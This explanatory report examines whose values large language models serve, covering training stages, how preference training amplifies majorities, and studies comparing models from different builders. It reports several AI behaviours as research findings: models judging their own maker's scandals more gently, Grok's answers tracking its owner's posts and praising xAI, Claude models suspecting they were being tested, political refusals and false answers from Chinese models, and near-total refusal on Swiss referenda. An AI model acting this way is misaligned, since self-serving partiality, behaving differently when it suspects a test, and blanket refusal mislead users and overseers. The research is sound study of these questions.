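# Whose Values AI Systems Serve When Different People Fund and Build Them

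## What does it mean for an AI system to serve someone's values?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system act on the intentions, preferences or values of some person or group. Most of the argument about it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of writing. In a later stage, called post-training, its builder trains it to behave in particular ways, such as answering questions, refusing certain requests, and taking or avoiding a side on abortion. The builder is the group that trains a system and decides how it should behave. The funder is whoever pays for that work and can therefore set conditions on it. Companies build most of the well-known models, but states, universities, volunteers and organisations with a public mission build them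 too.

The definition doesn't specify who "some person or group" is. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) splits the problem into a technical part, how to get chosen values into a machine reliably, and a normative part, which values to choose and who has the right to choose them. Progress on the technical part does not settle the normative one, because a model could follow its builder's wishes perfectly and serve nobody else.

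In economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf an agent acts. An AI system has many possible principals (developers, users, regulators, people who never use the system but live with its effects), and they want different things. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve that, rather than simply whether it is aligned. LaCroix argues that a system can perform transparently and almost flawlessly while pursuing one group's goals in ways that set back another's.

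### Instructions, preferences, interests and values

A user might ask a chatbot for a diet to lose ten kilos in a month. The instruction is to write the diet. The user's past behaviour may reveal a preference for crash diets over slow ones. A slower diet is probably in the user's interest, meaning that it would be better for them. The user's values are their beliefs about what ought to happen, and these might favour a frank warning followed by respect for an adult's choice. When the instruction, preference, interest and values conflict, a builder has to decide which the model should follow.

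Gabriel considers several things an AI system could be aligned with and finds a problem with each. Following instructions literally can defeat their purpose, as in the story of King Midas. In a boat-racing computer game, an artificial agent that was meant to finish the race circled endlessly to collect points. Intentions can be misinformed or malicious. People's choices reveal preferences for things that harm them, and preferences about how others should live. People with few opportunities also learn to want less, so a system that follows their preferences will give them less. Asking what people would want if they were rational and well informed removes some errors, but such a person can still want to hurt somebody. Serving people's interests works better, but a person may benefit from stealing without being entitled to steal. Gabriel favours principles that combine these elements, chosen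 by a process that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

Builders have relied mostly on preferences, because they are easy to collect by asking people which of two answers is better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor stand-in for values. A preference records that a person ranks one option above another but not why, and without the reason nobody can tell how the ranking should apply to a new case. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot, and sometimes those values cannot be measured on a single scale. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom may have no ranking, which is different from being indifferent, and a single numerical score cannot represent that. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*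 (Li, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments on decision-making in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes that builders instead ask people about the criteria they apply when they choose, leaving out criteria that are only a means to something else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have each system meet standards that fit its social role, such as those of a good assistant or a good tutor, with everyone who has a stake in the system negotiating those standards. This approach accounts for people's reasons better than a set of comparisons does, but it is much harder to carry out. It also leaves the dispute about whose values count to be settled in the negotiation.

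### Where values enter a model

A model's builder first decides, on its own, which text to collect for training and which to filter out. What the model learns about the world, and about what people admire or despise, depends on those decisions. A smaller group that starts from another organisation's open weights (a model's trained parameters, released so that others can run and retrain them) inherits the results of that organisation's decisions.

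The builder then shows the model example answers to imitate. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced how this changes a model's stance on contested questions. They saved copies of several Llama (Meta) and Qwen (Alibaba) models at intervals during training, asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to sort the replies into support, neutral and oppose. When one small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral replies on immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of the training. When the same starting model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset for teaching general instruction-following, it moved 15 points towards support. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that wrote the replies in WildChat.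 If so, the people deciding the model's stance at this stage include whoever picked the dataset and, indirectly, the builder of the upstream model, whose outputs the new model learned from.

Some builders also publish a specification, a written statement of how the model should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes to the company's specification, and members of the public can send feedback. OpenAI credits the public with many changes, but staff from across its departments approve the final text. Anthropic's specification, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for its model. It distinguishes people whose instructions the model should weigh, such as paying businesses and users, from people whose interests the model should weigh,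 such as third parties in a conversation. It also asks the model to look past users' immediate requests to their deeper goals and long-term wellbeing. So a company that trains on preferences can still write interests and values into its instructions.

Specifications can shape training directly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has its model criticise and revise its own answers using the written principles, which reduces reliance on human feedback. The company drew the 2023 version of the principles from sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

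Human raters are still part of the process, but the public knows little about the current ones. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the published documents for six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. For the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors. About half were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three-quarters were under 35, and the company screened them partly by how well their judgements agreed with its researchers'. Anthropic's raters from the same year all lived in the United States, and its researchers mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Chalkidis found no information of this kind for GPT-4 and its successors. Raters choose between answers, but the developer selects the raters and may also influence their choices. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) cites research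 in which paid annotators put what they thought the client expected ahead of their own views, so a more varied pool of raters would not necessarily produce equally varied judgements.

The builder uses the raters' choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores new answers so that people don't have to read them all. Builders usually make a reward model by retraining an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward model keeps some of the original model's value biases, so its scores aren't neutral. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model made from Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love". One made from Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference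 data.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs under identical conditions. The gap narrowed as they added data, and closing it between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The same number did not close it when the starting model was Qwen. These results cover only one-word answers on two dimensions of value, a small part of what a model does. Still, a group that trains somebody else's model on its own raters' opinions shares the decision about the model's values with that model's builder, whether or not it means to.

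After a model is trained, the business deploying it can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's words. The business chooses these instructions within limits set by the builder. In its specification, OpenAI ranks its own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. A user can override the default against abuse by asking for mockery, but cannot override the rule against helping with a bomb. Most of the specification consists of defaults, which matter because they apply whenever nobody has asked for anything different.

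Finally, the law the builder works under shapes how the system behaves. Legislatures, regulators and courts decide what the law requires, and the builder decides how to apply it to the system's behaviour. OpenAI lists lawbreaking among the things its strictest rules are meant to prevent, and Askell and colleagues name legal constraints, along with commercial viability and reputation, as considerations behind Anthropic's more detailed guidelines. The resulting behaviour also affects users in other countries, who did not vote for the lawmakers.

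### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

The step from raters to behaviour has a standard mathematical form, and it treats minorities harshly. Give each answer a score r, its reward. The usual model of a rater's choice between answers A and B is

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean an even split. If 60% of raters prefer A, the difference has to be ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. No information has been lost yet, since anyone who knows the 0.405 can recover the 60%.

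The loss comes when the builder trains a model on those scores. The aim is to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that the best solution gives each of two competing answers a probability proportional to

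(starting probability) × p^(1/β)

where p is the share of raters who prefer it. Builders typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1 the exponent is 10. From even starting odds, A therefore beats B by 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time. The 40% of raters who wanted B would see it roughly once in sixty tries.

If the recruited pool has the shares reversed and the rest of the procedure stays the same, B gets the 98%. On a panel of 40 people who all vote on the question, the two outcomes differ by eight people. The table applies the formula to other splits, always from even starting odds.

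| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If the builder removes the penalty altogether, the model always gives the top-scored answer, however slim the majority, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls "preference collapse". But a heavier penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point, which can also introduce bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines starting models that already lean 99 to 1. If the starting model in the example above leans that strongly towards B, and β is 0.1, the trained model gives A only about 37% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer it, because the lean learned from the original training text outweighs the raters' preference.

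In real training, this happens less than the formula suggests, at least on political questions. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference data did little to change the stances a model had already learned from example answers, because the preferred and rejected answers tend to express the same values. There were exceptions, as one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. When they built data in which the two answers expressed different values, training could reshape the model's stances, in ways that varied with the algorithm. The worked example is best read as showing the direction in which the method pushes a model when raters disagree.

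Amplifying a majority can sometimes be useful. Raters disagree in 37% of cases in one widely used dataset, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error, which a strong majority rule cleans up. Their remedy for excessive amplification sets the weight on variety separately from the weight on staying near the starting model. The right setting reproduces the raters' split exactly, but the quality of the writing starts to drop before that point, and they recommend something in between. The builder's engineers choose the setting, which amounts to deciding how much minorities count.

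### Three tests of a broadly aligned system

In the rest of this report, a system is "broadly aligned" if it serves the preferences of many different groups. Three tests can show whether it does.

Representation is the degree to which a model's defaults match the spread of people's views. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that picks the minimum wage 99% of the time fails this test, even though it sides with the majority. The test only makes sense for questions on which reasonable people differ; a model shouldn't reproduce the public's mistakes in arithmetic. The result also depends on which public is used for comparison, since a model could match Americans closely and Indonesians hardly at all.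 And because the test uses preferences as its standard, it has the weaknesses that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, which is one reason not to rely on it alone.

A model would show partiality to its builder if it judged the same conduct more gently when the builder was responsible than when a competitor was. This is worth checking because OpenAI lists keeping its "license to operate" among the three goals behind its specification, and Askell and colleagues describe help that creates serious risks to Anthropic as undesirable. Neither is an instruction to flatter the company, and OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products such as ChatGPT. But these are statements of intent, and a model's behaviour can depart from them in either direction.

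The last test, power to change, is whether the people a system serves can alter it. This power ranges from adjusting the tone of a reply to retraining the weights or holding a vote that binds the builder. Peter and Devlin reviewed several projects that gathered views from under-represented groups and placed all of them at the consultative end of the scale, where people gave input but somebody else decided the final shape of the model. Consultation can still improve representation, but it leaves participants with no remedy if the builder later changes its mind.

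Who builds an AI system, who can change it and whom it serves are separate matters. A company might carefully match its system to the public's views but keep every decision about it to itself. A volunteer project might let anyone retrain its model but release it with defaults that mainly suit the volunteers.

### Three claims about builders

One claim is that whose preferences a model serves depends on who trains it. This is plausible because the builder makes the decisions, or sets limits on them, at nearly every stage of training. But builders have much in common. Chalkidis found that all the companies surveyed pursue the same three objectives of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Developers also often train their models on one another's outputs. To support the claim, researchers would need to measure differences between models and show that these depend on the builder, and not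 just on the base model or the language of the question.

Another view is that decentralised builders, many separate groups that each train or adapt their own systems, serve more people than a few central companies do. Peter and Devlin argue that current methods reflect the preferences of a narrow reference group and strengthen institutions that are already influential, so control over alignment should move to particular communities, for particular uses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also prefer, on philosophical grounds, many systems under different agreed standards to one system for all of humanity. Both arguments depend on whether local groups gain real control. A system adapted from an upstream model may keep much of that model's character, and a community has its own majorities and insiders.

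Mission-driven builders are organisations whose founding documents put a public purpose above profit. Such a builder has a stated reason to serve people who will never pay it, but it also has to fund the work. Askell and colleagues call Claude central to Anthropic's commercial success and that success central to its mission, which leaves open what happens when the two conflict. A builder's mission also need not be its model's goal. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow the chain of command, with OpenAI at the top.

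## Do models from different builders show different values?

If the preferences a model serves depend on who trains it, models from different builders should answer the same questions differently. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly by comparing American companies' models with Chinese companies' models, and the results appear to conflict. In some studies the models give almost the same answers, while in others their answers differ by the builder's country, company or owner.

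One possible explanation is that models from different builders give similar answers to general moral and political questions, such as whether divorce is acceptable or whether a country should have a minimum wage, but different answers when the builder, or the state that governs it, has a stake in the question. Most of the evidence fits this explanation, but some doesn't.

### General moral and political questions

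In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave two surveys to ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones. In the first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rate how well 36 statements on matters such as loyalty, equality and purity describe them. The second was 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can ever be justified. Every model took each survey 20 times, and the researchers compared its average answers with those of about 6,200 Chinese and American people.

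The researchers treated each set of answers as a list of numbers, adjusted it to remove any general tendency to give high or low ratings, and calculated the cosine similarity between each model's list and each person's. This measure is 1 when two lists have the same pattern, 0 when the patterns are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Chinese people was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for models from Chinese companies (about 0.285) than for models from American ones (about 0.315). On the moral questionnaire, the builder's country made no detectable difference to the gap. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was a Chinese citizen, narrowed the gap only slightly.

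The moral questionnaire separates Chinese and American respondents poorly, since the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. But all 20 models leaned towards the Americans more strongly than that average did. A bigger limitation is that the World Values Survey comparison covered only ethical questions. Some of the survey's questions, including those on security and political regimes, had no Chinese answers, so Haslett and colleagues could not test the subjects on which a Chinese builder has most reason to be careful.

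*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a smaller comparison of three models, also found no home advantage. Bielik, a model trained for Polish and Central European use, matched Chinese personas better than it matched the Slovak population used to represent its home region.

Models from different builders also resemble one another in their party politics. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) took policy questions from Smartvote, an online questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and put them to 66 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel. The study did not include Apertus, the open model from Swiss public institutions. Barmettler compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. All 66 models fell in one narrow region to the left of the parliament's centre.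 On the left–right axis, they varied less than the politicians within each of four of the six main parties.

Neither the builder's country nor whether a model was open or closed predicted the values it showed. The p-value was 0.87 for each, so chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed 87% of the time. The sample was too small to rule out slight effects, but a large national divide would have shown up.

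Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official booklets from 48 Swiss referenda and asked them to vote yes or no. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version of the test, leaving eight models. This time most models agreed most with centre and centre-right parties, and a model's position on Smartvote did not predict its votes.

The referenda also showed differences between builders that the questionnaire had not. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 97.9% of the votes, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in 60.4%. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, and the model from the French company Mistral on 8. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so they seem to have tended to vote no regardless of a proposal's politics. Some models may have learned the results from news coverage in their training text, although the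 models with known release dates chose the winning side about as often in referenda held after their release.

### What a questionnaire can miss

Surveys make it easy to compare models with people, but a model's answers depend on how the question is asked. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. Switching from English to Spanish or French changed the order of four or five of the ten possible pairs of models, though some of those pairs had scored nearly the same in English. An audit in English could therefore rank one company's model to the left of another's and be wrong for most of their users.

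Comparisons between models are more reliable than this suggests when the language stays the same. Barmettler cites research in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in answers and the phrasing of the question explained under 2%. But people use these models in more than one language, and Mistral's model gave a consistent answer across the four Swiss national languages on only half of the referenda.

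Leaving out the models that refuse the most questions may hide some of the differences between builders, because builders train their models when to refuse. Five of Haslett and colleagues' 20 models refused some World Values Survey questions on every attempt, including whether abortion is justifiable, and so dropped out of that part of the analysis. Barmettler excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the Smartvote questions.

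### How models describe political figures

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. The prompt didn't ask for opinions or hint that anyone would look for a judgement. In a fresh conversation, the same model then read the description and rated how its writer seemed to feel about the person, from very negative to very positive. Claude, for instance, rated its own description of Edward Snowden as neutral. The researchers also tagged each figure with political causes, using 61 tags, to see which causes each model's descriptions favoured.

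Models from Western countries were relatively positive about figures associated with equality, minority groups, and freedom and human rights. The sharpest contrast was between American models writing in English and Chinese models writing in Chinese. The American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the builder from the effect of the language, because both differ. The regional averages also mix the two effects, because Russia's YandexGPT answered only in Russian and English while Claude answered in all six languages.

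The published article is more cautious about this than Buyl and colleagues' 2024 preprint. The preprint described the combined effect of language and region as even more pronounced than either alone, while the article says only that it "may be". The article also refers to sentiment instead of "moral assessments". It adds as limitations that nobody systematically checked the tags and that all the queries came from a server in Belgium. The models, political figures and main findings are the same in both versions.

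Comparisons within one country and one language give better evidence that the builder matters. Among American models writing in English, Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. The owners' politics alone would hardly predict that grouping. Among Chinese models writing in Chinese, the search company Baidu's model leaned towards economic strategy and central planning, and Alibaba's towards sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was building for customers in China while Alibaba wanted to do well on international rankings. If so, the intended customers shaped the models as much as the builder's nationality did.

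These findings conflict less with the survey results than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Haslett and colleagues compared models with people, while Buyl and colleagues compared models with one another, after subtracting the average rating for each tag. Models can all be much closer to Americans than to Chinese people and still differ consistently from one another. The studies also covered different subjects, and Beijing treats Hong Kong's opposition, unlike divorce, as a matter of state.

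### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

Chinese law gives the state direct influence over how models behave. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes rules that took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. In 2024, 238 services completed this filing. Companies must also train on lawful data, and screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content. Article 21 penalises violators under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The Cyberspace Administration audits how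 models answer politically sensitive questions, and a campaign in the spring and summer of 2025 led several companies to tighten their filters.

To see whether this affects the models, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations per question for nearly all of them. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models, all versions of GPT and Llama, refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

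About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. But the rates for Baichuan and ChatGLM, which are also Chinese, were only about 8%, so inaccuracy separates the Chinese models from the American ones less clearly than refusal does.

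Refusals were less common when the questions were in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If censorship of the Chinese internet alone explained the refusals, by leaving the models less to learn from, they should have mostly disappeared in English. Pan and Xu also found that the gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, about topics that a censored Chinese search engine still covers. The gap should have persisted if Chinese models were simply weaker or more reluctant to talk about politics in general.

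The timing of the releases also suggests that regulation played a role. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the four, was the only Chinese model tested in a version released before the rules took effect. But it also came out of a university, which may be the real reason it refused less. Pan and Xu stress that their comparison is observational and cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. Their questions were all about Chinese politics, so the results don't show whether American models have blind spots about American politics.

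The US government has used its position as a customer to influence AI systems. Humphreys (2025), in *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*, describes an executive order of July 2025 that requires companies seeking federal business to keep their systems free from "top-down ideological bias". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as an example. Humphreys sees a contradiction in demanding unbiased AI while dictating how it should treat a contested subject. The order is a funder's condition because it applies only to companies that want to sell to the government, whereas the Chinese rules bind any company offering such a service to the public.

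### How models discuss their own builders

A company's most obvious stake is in its reputation. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models protect their maker's reputation. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They then had 21 models, three from each company, discuss the stories in response to 25 prompts, which asked, for example, whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the chief executive. Other AI models graded each reply from 1 to 5 on language, content and completeness, and the average measured how favourable the reply was. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods before running the test.

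A raw comparison of scores would mislead, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are kinder to everyone. Finke and Casper therefore modelled each score as

score = overall average + model + story + grader + prompt + θ × χ + error

where χ is ½ if the story is about the model's own company and −½ if it isn't. The terms for model, story, grader and prompt absorb general leniency and the seriousness of each scandal. What remains is θ, the company's partiality.

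Suppose, with invented numbers, that xAI's models average 0.60 on stories about xAI and 0.50 on stories about other companies, on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap of 0.10 might only mean that xAI's scandals are milder. But if other companies' models average 0.45 on the xAI stories and 0.50 on the rest, xAI's scandals are worse by 0.05, and the partiality of xAI's models is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

A partiality of 1 would mean that a company's models were entirely favourable to that company and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. The last column of the table converts the measured results to points on the graders' five-point scale.

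| Company | Partiality (θ) | 95% confidence interval | Points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

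The effect is clear for the top four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both profess a public mission. It is absent for the other three, Google, Meta and Alibaba. For OpenAI's models the effect is only a seventh of a point, which nobody would notice in one conversation, although across hundreds of millions of users it could still affect a company's reputation. For xAI it is about four times as large.

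Finke and Casper offer three possible causes but no evidence to show which is right. A company might train its model to protect the company, either deliberately or by accident, for example by using its own employees' writing as training data. Or the model might develop the tendency on its own because it has information about who made it. At the four companies whose models showed an effect, the newest model was the least partial. This could be progress, or newer models could be better at recognising a test. At least 23 replies from two Claude models showed some suspicion of a test, typically when the news had broken after their training ended. The results for the Chinese companies are less reliable than the others because the news search found only ten suitable stories about DeepSeek and two about Alibaba, so the researchers had to add more by hand.

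### Grok and its owner

xAI's high score fits several public episodes from 2025 in which Grok's behaviour followed Musk's views or interests. Finke and Casper recount that the company's head of engineering admitted to a change in Grok's system prompt, aimed at sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Later, Grok was found to be looking up Musk's posts on X before answering about Israel and Gaza. A blog post about this was among the stories in Finke and Casper's test. When they asked Grok 4.3 how a user should change their dealings with xAI in light of it, the model advised no change and praised the company's transparency.

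xAI also acknowledged that a change to Grok's software had steered it towards a particular political topic, according to Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. That year Grok produced antisemitic material as well. An article in Rationale Magazine attributes this to attempts to correct the "liberal bias" that Musk saw in other chatbots, but that is a commentator's interpretation, and the cause may have been something else.

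Editing a system prompt takes minutes and doesn't require retraining the model, so an owner with enough control over the company can take just an afternoon to change what millions of people read about a subject. The search through Musk's posts is harder to interpret, because the model might have been following instructions or might have learned that it belongs to Musk's company.

### Text that a government pays for

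A government can also influence models that it neither builds nor regulates. Waight and colleagues traced how this happens in six linked studies, mostly about China. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for wording from some 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, shared long passages with these articles. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached almost 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had been copied to other sites.

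American companies don't publish their training data, but their models could complete distinctive phrases from the state's articles, which suggests that the models were trained on them. To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues trained an open Llama model further on it. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other news from state-controlled media had a weaker effect, and ordinary Chinese web text had the weakest. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy.

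Commercial models behave as this would predict. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges who did not know which was which rated the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they did so about half the time. Across 37 other countries with a language largely their own, models were more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive on its own, and that Llama's extra training may not resemble what companies do. But the six studies together are persuasive. Governments pay for this text and give it away, while many independent newspapers charge for theirs, so a company that collects free text will tend to collect the government's text.

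Other evidence points to a larger role for the builder. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared publicly downloadable versions of seven small models from before and after post-training. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from neutral to favouring China at odds of about 18 to 1.

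However, Qwen was the only Chinese model to end up clearly pro-China, and chance alone would produce a result as strong as six matches out of seven about one time in eight. Bladon and Bent also concede that the earlier versions may have had biases that their test failed to bring out. Before post-training, all seven models leaned at least slightly more towards China in Chinese than in English, which may be a sign of such biases, though these shifts were mostly smaller than the ones post-training produced. The test also used border incidents between various countries, whereas Chinese state media writes most about China's leaders and institutions. On those subjects, whoever pays for the text may well matter as much as the builder does.

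The language of a source can itself affect how a model treats it. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that eastern and western models both tended to favour Chinese and were biased against Russian. It also reports some evidence that each group favoured the dominant language of its place of origin.

### Does a stake explain the differences?

Three builders appear in several of these studies, so their results can be roughly compared. DeepSeek's models answered moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people, yet one refused over a third of the questions on Chinese politics, and others were gentler on DeepSeek than on its rivals. Grok fell in the same centre-left cluster as the other models on the Swiss questionnaire, despite Musk's aim of countering liberal bias, but xAI had the highest partiality score. Alibaba's models did not favour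 Alibaba, but its Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China. In each case, the models looked ordinary on general questions but unusual on some question that mattered to their company, its owner or its government. The studies used different versions of these models, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

General values are likely to converge because builders train on much of the same web text, pursue the same stated objectives and often train on the outputs of one another's models. The Chinese rules call for socialist values in general, but the audits that Pan and Xu describe concentrate on politically sensitive questions. A Chinese company may therefore have little reason to spend money changing what its model says about divorce.

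Some results don't fit the idea that models diverge where their builders have a stake. Google and Meta have reputations to protect as much as OpenAI does, but their models showed no partiality. Gemini and Grok differed on progressive values in general, and the models split widely over Swiss referenda where no AI company had an obvious interest. A stake seems to make divergence more likely without guaranteeing it, and builders also differ in training habits that serve nobody in particular. A proper test would ask the same current models, in the same languages, about subjects where their builders have a stake and subjects where they don't, including some that are awkward for the US government as well as the Chinese government.

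The line between the two kinds of question can also move. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Pan and Xu warn that companies outside China could unknowingly pass on such restrictions by building on Chinese models. They cite GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists that runs on Alibaba's Qwen and has already drawn complaints about such restrictions.

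## Why might many builders serve more people than a few?

If models differ on matters where their builders have a stake, one remedy is to have more builders, so that no single builder's interests decide what everyone gets. Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, made a detailed case for this in July 2026. *The Future Worth Building Is Human* proposes "decentralized alignment", in which there are many models and the people who own each one shape it, instead of one maker shaping a single model for everybody.

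### From local knowledge to local values

The argument borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no planner, however clever, could run an economy well, because the necessary facts are scattered among millions of people. For example, a shipper who makes a living from half-empty steamers knows which ones have room this week. Turning such facts into statistics for a central office removes the details that made them useful. Hayek counted people's aims as part of this scattered knowledge, writing of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

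Thinking Machines accepts that AI can advance quickly without the knowledge individuals hold in chess and mathematics, where people can state the goal exactly and nothing relevant is hidden. Running a shop or a kitchen is different, because the goals are complex and much of the know-how has never been written down. The company extends this point to values, which individuals also hold and which keep changing, so a lab that trains a model and then freezes it has at best a snapshot of them.

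On this account, even a well-meaning lab builds its own values into its model. Labs use their current model to write training data for the next one and to grade its answers, so each model inherits the character of the one before it, and every customer gets that same character. When a single place sets values, as Grok's system prompt does, people also have a reason to try to take control of it, however well it is run. Thinking Machines adds that governments and companies have a reason to look after people because they currently depend on people's work, and that this reason would weaken if AI did most of the work.

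Thinking Machines argues that users' values have to be trained into a model's weights, because users telling a central model what they value in a prompt changes its surface behaviour but not its deeper habits. If prompts could change those habits, anyone could use one to remove the model's safeguards.

A community can probably change somebody else's model more by retraining it than by only writing a prompt. When Haslett and colleagues prompted models to respond as Chinese citizens, the answers barely changed. Retraining has limits too, since some of the original models' biases survived it in Christian and colleagues' tests.

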